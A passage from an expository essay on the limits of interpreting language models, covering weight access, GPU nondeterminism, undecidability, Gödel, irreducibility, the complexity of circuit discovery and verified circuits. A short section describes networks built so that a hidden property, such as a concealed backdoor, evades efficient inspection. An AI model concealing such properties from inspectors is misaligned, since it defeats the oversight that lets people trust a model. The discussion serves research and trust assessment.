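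Copying also lets different laboratories study the same network. According to the essay, researchers who work with the image classifier InceptionV1 all know neuron 4c:447 as a car detector. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron in one animal cannot send it to a colleague, and usually loses access to it before long.

Researchers can change single parts of a neural network and observe the effects. Hilton and colleagues (2020) removed features from a game-playing network so that it no longer responded to one type of enemy but kept its other skills. Cammarata and colleagues (2021) rebuilt a large piece of an image network from scratch and inserted their version into the original. Nobody outside a black hole can do anything comparable, because someone who throws an object in cannot choose which part of the interior it changes or find out what it did there.

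Researchers can also record how a model develops. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can log every weight, gradient and error value during training. Developers may choose to keep only occasional snapshots because a full log for a large model would be enormous. By contrast, under the no-hair theorems, an outside observer can measure only a black hole's mass, charge and angular momentum, which don't reveal the history of the star that collapsed to form it.

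### Secret weights

The table's entries for language models assume that the researcher has the file of weights. Many researchers don't, because some companies keep their models' weights secret. An outside scientist may be as unable to read those weights as an astronomer is to see inside a black hole. Secrecy can also distort the field, because if the most capable models are secret, independent researchers have to study others, and their findings may not apply to the secret ones.

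The obstacle to reading a secret model's weights is legal and commercial. The company's own staff can read the file, and the company could publish it, or a court could order it to let inspectors in. No such decision could get a signal out from behind an event horizon. A secret model also answers customers' questions, and every answer depends on the weights, so people without the file still get some information about them.

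If a company kept a model's weights secret and then deleted every copy, the weights might be lost for good. Retraining would probably not recover the same weights unless the company had kept the training data, its order, the random starting values and the details of the hardware. But any record can be destroyed, so this gives no reason to think that weights which still exist are unknowable.

### Rounding errors and storage

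A more technical objection is that the same model doesn't always give the same results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that identical weights, prompts and software can produce different text on different graphics processors, the chips that usually run these models, even when the model always picks the most probable token instead of choosing at random.

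The cause is rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, whose exact sum is 0.2. In a common 16-bit format, adding them in that order gives about 0.2002, but adding 0.1 and 0.2 first, and then −0.1, gives about 0.2012.

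Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and add the pieces in parallel. How they do this depends on the hardware and on how much work they have at once. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. According to He and the company Thinking Machines Lab (2025), as reported in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions, even if the calculation is repeatable for a given batch. One user's answer may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

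Such differences are tiny and usually don't affect the text. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, they matter when two candidates for the next token are almost equally probable. Rounding can then change which one has the higher probability, and because the model continues from the token it just produced, the rest of the text may be completely different.

This looks a little like quantum uncertainty, but engineers can remove it. They can run the model on the same machine with the same batch, or fix the order of the additions. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents ReproFuse, a system in which the order depends only on the dimensions of the calculation. Its developers say that it repeats results more reliably than an earlier method, with much less slowdown. Even if their figures turn out to be optimistic, exact reruns are possible with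 some loss of speed.

Rounding affects what we should try to explain. When two tokens are nearly tied, the model may choose one over the other only because of the order in which a chip added some numbers. A good explanation would be that the two were almost tied, which would hold on every machine.

Storage is the other practical difficulty, but researchers can avoid keeping every activation by storing the prompts and recomputing activations when needed. An imaginary model with 100 layers, vectors of 10,000 numbers and 40,000 feed-forward units in each layer would produce about 10 megabytes of activations per token, at two bytes per number and leaving out attention. A conversation of 1,000 tokens would need 10 gigabytes, which is easy to store, but a trillion tokens would fill ten million one-terabyte drives.

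Recording a model's activations for every possible prompt is physically impossible. There are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens alone, but only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. This limit rules out listing everything a model does, but an explanation need not be a list. The explanation of the small "exclusive or" network, one sum minus a correction, covers infinitely many pairs of inputs in a single line. The limit on storage doesn't determine whether a language model could be explained in a similar way.

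### Theory without observation, observation without theory

Physicists who study black holes and researchers who study language models have nearly opposite problems. General relativity describes what happens to matter after it crosses the horizon, and for the simplest kind of black hole a student can do the calculation, but nobody outside can check the result. The theory also predicts a singularity at the centre, where space and time break down. Many physicists take this as a sign that the theory fails there, and only 40.5 per cent of respondents to the survey by Afshordi and colleagues thought that infalling matter ends in a singularity. Observations from inside the horizon would help to settle the question if they could be sent out.

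Proposed explanations of parts of a language model are relatively easy to check. If somebody proposes that a certain group of units tracks whether a sentence is in the past tense, a colleague can switch those units off and see what changes. But researchers have no theory of the whole model to check, and the equations that engineers wrote do not amount to one.

A physicist with a new idea about black-hole interiors may never find out whether it is true, while an interpretability researcher with a new idea about a model's weights could start testing it the same afternoon. This is a reason for optimism about understanding the weights, because no known law of physics keeps the necessary data from someone who has the file, so wrong explanations need not persist for lack of evidence.

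Access to the weights does not guarantee that a correct explanation exists in a form anyone could find or use. The other possible barriers all concern what people can work out from data they already have. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can answer certain questions about computer programs, even when the whole program is available to read, so free access to the weights does not remove this limit.

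## Questions that no procedure can answer

The best-known of these questions is whether a program will ever stop, which computer scientists call the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and waiting longer may not reveal which kind a program is. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no procedure gives the right answer for every program and every input.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

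A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another as its input, or even take itself. Turing's proof uses this fact. In modern terms it runs as follows:

1. Suppose someone has written a program H that takes the text of any program, together with an input for it, and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. With H in hand, it is easy to write a second program, D. It takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop with its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.
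3. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D runs for ever. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.

H is wrong either way, so nobody can write such a program.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) presents his theorem as covering any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. One example is whether a program ever prints a given password. Suppose a tester could always tell. For any program P and input x, we could write a new program that runs P on x without printing anything, and then prints the password. The new program would print the password only if P stops on x, so the tester could be used to solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't cover questions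 about a program's text, such as whether it has more than a hundred lines, which anyone can answer by counting.

Only a class of questions can be undecidable, not a single yes-or-no question. For any one program, the correct answer is either "yes" or "no", so a second program that always prints that answer solves the problem, even if nobody knows which answer it is. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it does not rule out finding the answer for a given model.

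Rice's theorem applies equally to web browsers, spreadsheets and payroll systems, yet programmers understand a great deal of such software. They can do so because they write code in parts with known purposes rather than dealing with arbitrary programs, and because their tools for finding errors are allowed to give inconclusive results. The theorem therefore can't explain why a language model is harder to understand than a browser.

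Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about AI. They accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system's outputs always meet a given standard, but propose building systems that provably meet it. One of their designs takes a model that always stops and adds a filter, a second program that checks each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless one. For instance, if a network's output is supposed to be a probability, the filter can replace any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. The combined system meets the standard whatever the weights are, so people can be certain that it does without understanding the network. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing down the standard. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*,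 is more doubtful about the theorem's relevance, and argues that it cannot in general settle whether one can decide if an arbitrary machine is moral or contained, for example.

The halting problem also limits what language models can do. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use it to prove that any model required to say whether each possible program stops will be wrong about infinitely many of them. But this proof doesn't limit what people can work out about models.

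### One pass through a fixed network

A single pass through a language model consists of a fixed number of simple calculations, so it always stops. A model also has a maximum input length, its context length, and only finitely many inputs fit within it. In principle, then, one can answer any question about the outputs by trying every input. For example, one could run every prompt to find out whether any of them makes the first token of a password the most probable continuation.

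With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, the number of inputs is about

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

Suppose each of the 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had carried out a billion billion passes per second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10^17 seconds ago. Together they would have completed

10^80 × 10^18 × (4 × 10^17) = 4 × 10^115 passes

and would hardly have begun. Many current models accept far longer inputs. So the question is decidable and the method is useless. Even a finished list would give only the outputs, with no account of how the model arrives at them.

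Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied a related type of network, the transformer encoder, which takes in a whole text and, in their set-up, accepts or rejects it, as a spam filter does. They asked when a procedure can determine whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. No procedure can do this for every idealised encoder that takes texts of any length and calculates with ever greater precision as the texts grow. A procedure does exist if the texts have a maximum length, or if the encoder stores each number in a fixed number of bits, although it may need an extremely large amount of computation. Real models store their numbers in a fixed number of bits, so they do not fit the idealised case.

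### Loops, tools and unlimited memory

People increasingly use language models as agents, which work in a loop with tools such as a file system or web browser. Melo and colleagues point out that even if a model always stops, the larger system it is part of may not.

Dale Schuurmans, a computer scientist at Google and the University of Alberta, demonstrated this with a real model in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023). He connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory and prompted it to imitate a simple machine that reads and writes zeros and ones on an endless tape. The machine has 15 states, and a table with 30 entries lists everything it can do. In state A, for example, it always moves one place to the right, and it switches to state B if it read a 0 but stays in A if it read a 1. The machine is universal, which means that with the right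 starting tape it can carry out any computation that any computer can.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) showed in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that the external memory is unnecessary. They let Gemini 1.5 Pro extend its own text without limit while the context window moved along the text, and found a single prompt with which the model correctly applied all 2,027 rules needed to imitate the same machine. Since the machine is universal, no procedure can decide for every starting text whether such a system will ever stop.

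The weights never change in these experiments. The undecidability comes from the unlimited memory and from the part of the models' behaviour that people understand best. Schuurmans remarks that nobody fully understands the overall behaviour of Flan-U-PaLM, but the 30 entries in the table are fully understood. A system can therefore be undecidable in this way even though the procedure it follows is completely clear.

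No real computer has unlimited memory. A closed machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, and if it is still running after that many steps, it must have repeated a state and will run forever. This makes halting decidable again, but a memory of only a million bits, an eighth of a megabyte, has about 10^301,030 states. Melo and colleagues add that checking a computer in this way takes a much bigger computer, and checking that one takes a bigger one still. In practice, developers often just limit the number of steps an agent can take.

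Gumbau Mezquita argues that finite memory helps less than it seems to, because a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of infinitely many finite systems, and a guarantee of safety would have to cover them all. He supports this with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. But he accepts that the safety of one fixed finite system is decidable, although working it out may take far too much computation. A file of weights is such a system. His argument is about forecasting what a self-modifying system will turn into, and if the system does change its weights, researchers can read and study the new ones too.

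### Gödel's theorems and self-description

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check any proof. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2013), the first theorem is that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The second theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

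The halting problem provides an example. Suppose a program goes through all possible proofs in the standard system for mathematics, one by one, and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. The program is easy to understand. If the system is consistent, the program will run for ever, but the system cannot prove that it will.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, uses Gödel to argue that language models cannot explain themselves, though the paper's main argument is about human-readable rules. Cheng reads Gödel as showing that a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself. According to Cheng, a larger system would not help, because something would then have to explain that system, and collaboration with people would not help either, because people cannot fully explain their own brains.

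This is not what Gödel proved. His theorems limit what a system can prove, and they don't prevent a system from describing itself in full. Consider this instruction:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction will write it out in full, including the part in quotation marks. Programmers use the same trick to write quines, programs that print their own source code. Even Gödel's own proof uses self-description. He numbered every formula and proof so that statements about numbers could also be statements about what the system can prove.

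Cheng could rightly reply that a model would not explain its weights by printing them. But Gödel's theorems are not about explanation, so they don't support this version of the claim. It is also unclear whether they apply to language models. The theorems apply only to consistent systems of axioms. A model has no axioms, and its outputs in one conversation may well contradict its outputs in another.

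Even if no system could explain itself, that limit would not apply to an outside observer. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, but the stronger axioms of set theory can prove it. Whether set theory is consistent is a separate question. A doctor can explain how a kidney works without first explaining how the doctor's own brain works, and researchers likewise don't need to explain their own minds before trying to explain a language model.

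Buono (2026) makes a more elaborate attempt in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, claiming that every consistent and sufficiently expressive system with finitely many symbols and rules has at least one theorem about its own blind spots that it cannot produce on its own. He reasons that each rule acts on a pattern in a formula and never on the rules as a whole. In one proof, he argues that a system which represented itself would need a representation inside the representation, and so on without end, which a finite system has no room for. The self-copying instruction above is a counterexample, since it is finite and leads to a complete copy of itself.

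Buono also wrongly assumes that, because a computer can list all of a system's derivations, it can decide whether the system can derive a given statement. The search will eventually find a derivation if one exists, but it may never end if none does. Suber warns in *Gödel's Proof* that being able to check a proof doesn't mean being able to test whether a statement has one, and for systems this powerful there is usually no such test. Some formal systems can also derive facts about their own limits. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that, if it is consistent, it cannot prove the statement Gödel constructed for it.

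Buono accepts that someone outside a system can prove its limits, and the people who study a language model are outside it. He also concedes that practical models are probably not expressive enough for his theorem to apply to them directly, but he thinks a similar limit holds for a model combined with a program that checks its output.

Gumbau Mezquita uses Gödel more carefully. He argues that an AI system might be safe even though a given formal system cannot prove that it is. This could happen with a program that runs without limit, but not with a single pass through a model, because every true statement about the result of a finite calculation can be proved by writing out the calculation in full. A true statement about all 10^4,699 inputs has the same kind of proof, although nobody could write it down.

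### Processes without a shortcut

An astronomer can work out where a planet will be in a thousand years without calculating its position on every day in between. For other processes, the only way to learn the outcome seems to be to go through every step. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a software company, calls such processes computationally irreducible.

One of his favourite examples is Rule 30. It starts with a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1, and produces the next row from it. A cell's new value is the "exclusive or" of two things: whether its left neighbour is 1, and whether the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1, with zeros on both sides, the first five rows are:

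```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

The only known way to find the middle digit of the millionth row is, in essence, to compute the rows before it.

Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), argues that trained networks rely on processes of this kind. In his view, training picks out some complicated computation that happens to give the right results, rather than assembling an orderly mechanism. Much of his evidence comes from small grids that he trained by changing one cell's rule at random and keeping the change if it did not make the result worse. In one experiment, each cell followed one of two rules, and the goal was a pattern that would die out after exactly 50 steps. The search succeeded, but most of the solutions were intricate and followed no recognisable method. It usually missed a simple solution, which was to put the second rule in a single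 well-chosen place. Wolfram concludes that one can trace every step in a trained system but should not expect a "global human-level explanation". He also thinks that forcing networks to be understandable would make them much less powerful.

The experiments are good evidence that training can arrive at an obscure solution when a clear one exists, but much weaker evidence that language models are irreducible. The grids were tiny, and random changes are a far cruder method than the one developers use for language models. Wolfram also judged mostly from pictures that there was no mechanism to be seen, and he may have missed one. He doesn't prove that the processes are irreducible and says only that "we can expect" them to be. He also grants that every irreducible system has pockets of reducibility, where simpler laws hold, as they do for a gas as a whole, though he is unsure whether we could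 learn anything we want to know from the pockets in a trained network.

If he is right and language models have no shortcuts, this would hardly matter for a single prompt, because running the model gives the outcome within seconds. It would matter for questions about prompts that nobody has tried. If running the model were the only way to learn what it does with a prompt, no explanation could replace the infeasible search through all of them, and people would have to do without guarantees about some kinds of behaviour, such as a guarantee that the model has no hidden password.

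They might still understand how the model works. Anyone who has read the definition of Rule 30 knows how each row is produced, and a chess programmer can explain how the program searches for good moves, even though the programmer has to run it to find out which move it will make. Wolfram could object that people wrote these rules and kept them short, whereas nobody chose the billions of weights in a language model. He compares a trained network to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, whose pattern has no explanation beyond which stones were there. But a mason could still point out which stones carry the load and what would happen if somebody removed one. Whether a language model has a similarly short and accurate description is a separate question from whether it has shortcuts, since Rule 30 appears to have no shortcuts, yet one sentence describes it completely.

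## The cost of computing an explanation

Even a decidable question about a network may have too many possible answers for a computer to try them all. Suppose a researcher wants to know which neurons produce a certain output. Each neuron is either in the circuit responsible or outside it, so a network of n neurons has 2^n candidate circuits. The "exclusive or" network has two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, and therefore four candidates. Removing a neuron means holding it at zero, which gives these outputs:

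| Hidden neurons kept | Inputs 0, 0 | Inputs 0, 1 | Inputs 1, 0 | Inputs 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| h1 and h2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the full network gives the right output for all four pairs of inputs. For a single pair, part of the network may be enough. For example, when both inputs are 1, the network gives the right output even without its hidden neurons, although it does so without calculating anything.

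Each additional neuron doubles the number of candidates. Ten neurons give 1,024 candidates, 31 give about two billion, and 300 give about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A search can be fast even when there are many candidates. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, give the example of the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest way to link a set of places. There are more than 10^41 ways to link 30 towns with 29 cables, but repeatedly adding the cheapest cable between two towns that are not yet connected, even indirectly, finds the cheapest network without checking them all. A claim that circuits are hard to find therefore needs a reason to think that no such shortcut exists.

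### Easy, hard and harder problems

Computer scientists compare problems by how fast the work grows with their size, n. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Yes-or-no problems with such a method form the class P and count as tractable. For 1,000 neurons, n³ is a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds, while 2^n is about 10^301 steps.

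The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that fast. Sudoku on grids of any size is an example, since a completed grid is easy to check. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. If any one of them could be solved in polynomial time, every problem in NP could be, and P and NP would be the same class. Most computer scientists think the two classes differ, but no one has proved it.

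Some problems seem to be harder still, such as deciding whether any small circuit matches the network on every input. Running a candidate circuit once can't confirm that it matches, because the computer would have to search for an input on which the circuit and the network disagree. Questions that ask whether some choice works in all cases belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy (NP is the first level). Researchers strongly believe that the hardest problems on the second level lie outside NP.

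Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, started applying these classes to the explanation of neural networks. They imagine a journal that lets a machine-learning system reject papers. One explanation for a rejection might be that the paper had more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that the system rejects every paper with both features. They call such a set of features a sufficient reason, and ask how hard it is to determine whether a decision has one of a given size. The problem is in P for a single unit and NP-complete for decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions. For networks with several layers, it is complete for the second level.

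This fits the common opinion that simple models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but a model that is easier to understand isn't always easier to compute explanations for. Barceló and colleagues report that when some features are fixed, counting the ways of filling in the rest that lead to acceptance is as hard for a single unit as for a whole network, although a single unit is far easier to understand. They don't claim that their measure is the right notion of interpretability.

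### Looking for the smallest circuit

Sufficient reasons are about a model's input, whereas Adolfi and colleagues ask about its internal parts. They study multi-layer perceptrons, networks built from layers of units like those in the "exclusive or" network. A circuit is a set of neurons together with all the connections among them, and it is sufficient if it gives the same output as the network on its own. Their basic problem is:

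Given a network M, an input x and a number u, find a circuit C with at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), or report that there is none.

This problem is NP-complete. If C(x) must equal M(x) for every input x, the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

The proof for a single input turns a known hard problem into a question about circuits. The known problem, called Clique, is whether some k people in a group all know each other. Given a list of who knows whom, one can build the following network:

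1. A single input neuron switches on the neurons in the next layer.
2. The next layer has one neuron for each person.
3. The third layer has one neuron for each pair of acquaintances, and it switches on only if the neurons of both people are on.
4. The output neuron gives 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are on, since k people form that many pairs.

For k = 3, the task is to find a circuit of at most eight neurons that still outputs 1. It needs the input neuron, the output neuron and three pair neurons, which leaves only three neurons for people. Three people include three pairs of acquaintances only if they all know each other, so a circuit of this size exists exactly when the group contains three mutual acquaintances. The same construction works for any k, but checking every group soon becomes infeasible as k grows. With 1,000 people and k = 50, there are about 10^85 groups to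 consider. A fast method that always found small circuits would also give a fast way to solve Clique and every other problem in NP.

This network has only four layers, so the problem remains hard even for shallow networks, although Barceló and colleagues had found that some questions about inputs are harder for deeper ones. The network also has just one input neuron, one output neuron and no weight larger than 1. Looking only for small circuits does not remove the difficulty either. Trying every circuit of u neurons takes roughly n^u runs, and if a second widely held conjecture is true, any method that always works has a running time in which the power of n grows with u. Searching for circuits of five neurons may therefore be feasible where searching for circuits of fifty is not.

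A researcher might accept a circuit that is only nearly the smallest, or a method that is usually right. Adolfi and colleagues considered five such compromises:

- a circuit that is too large by at most a fixed number of neurons
- a circuit as close to the smallest as one likes, in percentage terms, in return for more computing time
- a fast method that is wrong in only a small number of cases
- a fast method that is right with high probability
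- a method that is always right and usually fast

They prove, again under standard conjectures, that none of these is available in general. Ruling out the second does not by itself rule out a fast method that always stays within, for example, twice the smallest size. The third result shows that the hard networks are more than a few exceptions. They could still be a tiny share of all networks, but the networks that training produces are also a tiny share.

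Finding the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also NP-complete when the inputs are given. So is finding the neurons that make the network give the same answer for other inputs when they are held at the activations they had for one input.

### Questions with cheap answers

Adolfi and colleagues also found questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, such as which neurons respond to a given concept. A researcher collects some inputs that contain the concept and some that do not, runs the network on all of them, and keeps the neurons whose activation is above a threshold for every input with the concept and below it for every input without it. This takes little computation because the computer can test each neuron separately. There may well be no such neuron, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

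The other question that takes little computation to answer is about quasi-minimal circuits. A quasi-minimal circuit is sufficient and contains at least one neuron, the breaking point, whose removal changes the output. To find one, a computer puts the neurons in some order and removes the first half. If the output stays the same, it removes half of the remainder as well, and if the output changes, it puts half of the removed neurons back. It keeps halving the range until it reaches a circuit that works but would fail without the next neuron in the order. This takes about 10 tests for 1,000 neurons and about 30 for a billion.

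A small example shows how much weaker this is than finding the smallest circuit. It comes from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, who describe a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and six parts:

- A outputs x2.
- B and C both output x1.
- D and E both output 1 if exactly one input is 1, and otherwise 0.
- F always outputs 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. B and C therefore cancel each other out, as do D and E, so the network always outputs x2. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, and this network has circuits of every grade.

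| Grade | What it guarantees | A circuit of this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing one particular part breaks it | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | B, D |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | A |

All six parts together already count as quasi-minimal, because the output is wrong without A. If A is first in the order of removal, the halving method returns the whole network. It correctly identifies A as essential but does not show that the other five parts are unnecessary. If A is last and the others are in reverse order, the method returns A, B and C.

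Existing tools for finding circuits have similar weaknesses. According to Adolfi and colleagues, a method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 removes components one at a time as long as the model's behaviour changes little. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why such tools often return circuits with unnecessary parts, or circuits that match the model on the test inputs but fail on others.

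### Why hard does not mean unknowable

These theorems meet some of the requirements for a barrier in principle, because they concern a definite question and apply to anyone trying to answer it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, point out that their results apply to all possible methods, whether people or machines carry them out, so an AI system studying another AI system would face the same limits. They also conclude that being able to see and change everything in a network does not by itself mean that questions about it can be answered with little computation. This is a fair objection to the view that access to the weights is enough, though they call their evidence preliminary.

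But the network in the Clique proof is easy to understand. Anyone who has read its description can say what each neuron does and why the output is 1. Finding its smallest sufficient circuit may still be infeasible, because that would mean finding a large group of people who all know each other. So the difficulty of this search doesn't show that the network is hard to understand.

An explanation also doesn't have to use the smallest circuit. A description of a car engine is still useful if it includes a few parts that the engine could run without. Some limit on size is necessary, since the whole network is always a sufficient circuit, but a circuit somewhat larger than the minimum might be good enough. The theorems make it unlikely that any fast method always comes close to the minimum, but they are less informative about how often a method would come close enough for a given purpose.

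Checking an explanation can be easier than finding one. For a single input, a researcher who guesses a small circuit, perhaps from experience with similar models, can confirm with one run that it is sufficient. If P differs from NP, the theorem rules out a fast method that always succeeds, but not a lucky or well-informed guess. When the circuit must be sufficient for all inputs, even checking it may be infeasible. This is a more serious problem because explanations are mostly needed for inputs that haven't been tried.

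Even NP-complete problems are often solvable in practice. Adolfi and colleagues note that one can efficiently translate the single-input problem into satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, but programs for solving it work reasonably well on many practical cases. The translation isn't available for the version with all inputs.

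A weaker objection is that the results cover only multi-layer perceptrons. Transformers contain such networks in their feed-forward parts, so Adolfi and colleagues argue that the results are also relevant to the search for circuits of neurons in language models. But if neurons are the wrong units of analysis, as the evidence for superposition suggests, researchers may prefer to look for circuits made of other parts, and would then need new theorems about how hard those circuits are to find.

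The proofs show that no fast method handles every network, but they use networks designed for the purpose, so it remains unclear whether trained networks are as hard to explain. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce a structure that makes circuits easier to find. For example, if a network does the same calculation in several places, a search is more likely to find one of them, although the researcher may then have several competing explanations. They argue, however, that the experiments so far are evidence against such a structure, because current tools give conflicting results and often find circuits that are not faithful.

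This is evidence that the current tools are unreliable, but it is weaker evidence that the problem is hard for trained networks. A tool can fail because it is badly designed or because it looks for the wrong kind of part. Adolfi and colleagues prove nothing specific to trained networks. They suggest studying learned weights for structure that separates easy cases from hard ones. They write that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks, since a slightly different question may be tractable and nearly as useful.

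### Networks built to hide something

Theoretical computer scientists have also proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can build networks with properties that no efficient inspection will find. This is a stronger kind of result than the hardness of finding the smallest circuit, because the hidden property may be the one an inspector wants to know about. It rules out any efficient inspection method that works for every network, whoever made it.

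Ordinary training may not produce such networks. A person who wants to hide a property can choose weights that conceal it, while training changes weights only to reduce the error on its data. Training therefore does not directly favor a property that makes no difference to any training example. Such a property might still arise as a side effect, and nobody has proved that it can't, but a carefully concealed property seems much less likely to arise by accident than by design.

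The result therefore matters more for trust than for the science of trained models. Someone who downloads a model from an unknown source cannot rule out, from the weights alone, that its maker hid something in it. A developer who ran the training and kept records can also check the data, the training program and the intermediate versions of the model, but this evidence is only as good as the developer's control over all three.

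### Circuits with a proof

Hadad and colleagues tested what can be achieved with small trained networks. The usual tools accept a circuit if it agrees with the network on a sample of inputs, but they require a proof that the two agree, within a set tolerance, on every input in a continuous region around the samples. They feed the same input to the full network and the candidate circuit, and use a program called a verifier to determine whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. They start with the whole network and go through its parts one by one, removing a part only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still agrees with the full network.

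They applied this to four image networks and compared it with the same search using only samples. In three of the networks, the parts are filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. Each circuit had to explain the network's output on three images and on inputs close to them. The table gives averages, and a circuit is "robust" if it agrees with the network on all of these inputs.

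| Task | Parts in the network | Parts in sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that are robust | Parts in proven circuits | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Photographs in ten categories | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

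Each sampled circuit took less than a second to compute, but most disagreed with the network on some inputs very close to the images on which they had matched it. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, and all were robust because the method guarantees it. Verification is NP-hard, so Hadad and colleagues limited each query to 45 seconds. Between 1 and 5 per cent of the robustness checks on sampled circuits timed out, and the table omits them.

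Hadad and colleagues also made some progress on finding the smallest circuits. In the six-part example, adding B to the working circuit A breaks it, and such reversals can stop a search that removes one part at a time before it reaches a smaller working circuit. They prove that reversals can't occur if the guarantee also covers a wide enough range of values for the removed parts, under a further condition on how those values may combine. A single pass through the parts then gives a subset-minimal circuit. In an experiment with 50 digit images, they calculated a lower limit on the size of any circuit that meets this standard. Some of the circuits they had found were that size, so no smaller circuit meets the standard. The worst-case theorems did not rule this out, but 31 neurons have only about two billion subsets, so the experiment is little guide to how the amount of computation grows with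 more neurons.

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle the most advanced models. The digit network needed about 20 seconds per neuron. At that rate, a language model with four million feed-forward neurons would take roughly two and a half years for one small group of inputs. The real time would be far longer, because each query takes longer on a larger network. Faster verifiers would reduce it, as would working with parts larger than single neurons.

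The size of the region also matters. In the digit experiment in the table, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the proven circuits grew to an average of 28.75 of the 31 neurons. Results were similar for the aircraft network, where the proven circuits kept an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters at the largest setting. In these cases the method worked and the computation was feasible, but the resulting circuit was almost as large as the network it was supposed to explain.

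## Whether a short explanation exists

If every accurate account of a language model were about as long as its weights, faster computers could not find a much shorter one, because none would exist. Mathematicians have an exact measure of how short a description can be.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of zeros and ones is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. One line of code can print a million zeros, so that string has very low complexity. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain the results in some form.

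"Almost certainly" comes from a counting argument. There are 2^n strings of n bits. Programs are strings of bits too, so the number of programs with at most k bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1

Each program prints at most one string. Shortening an n-bit string by at least ten bits requires a program of at most n − 10 bits, and there are only 2^(n−9) − 1 of these. So fewer than one string in 512 can be shortened by at least ten bits, and fewer than one in 500,000 by at least twenty. Novels and photographs, which compress well, are among the rare exceptions.

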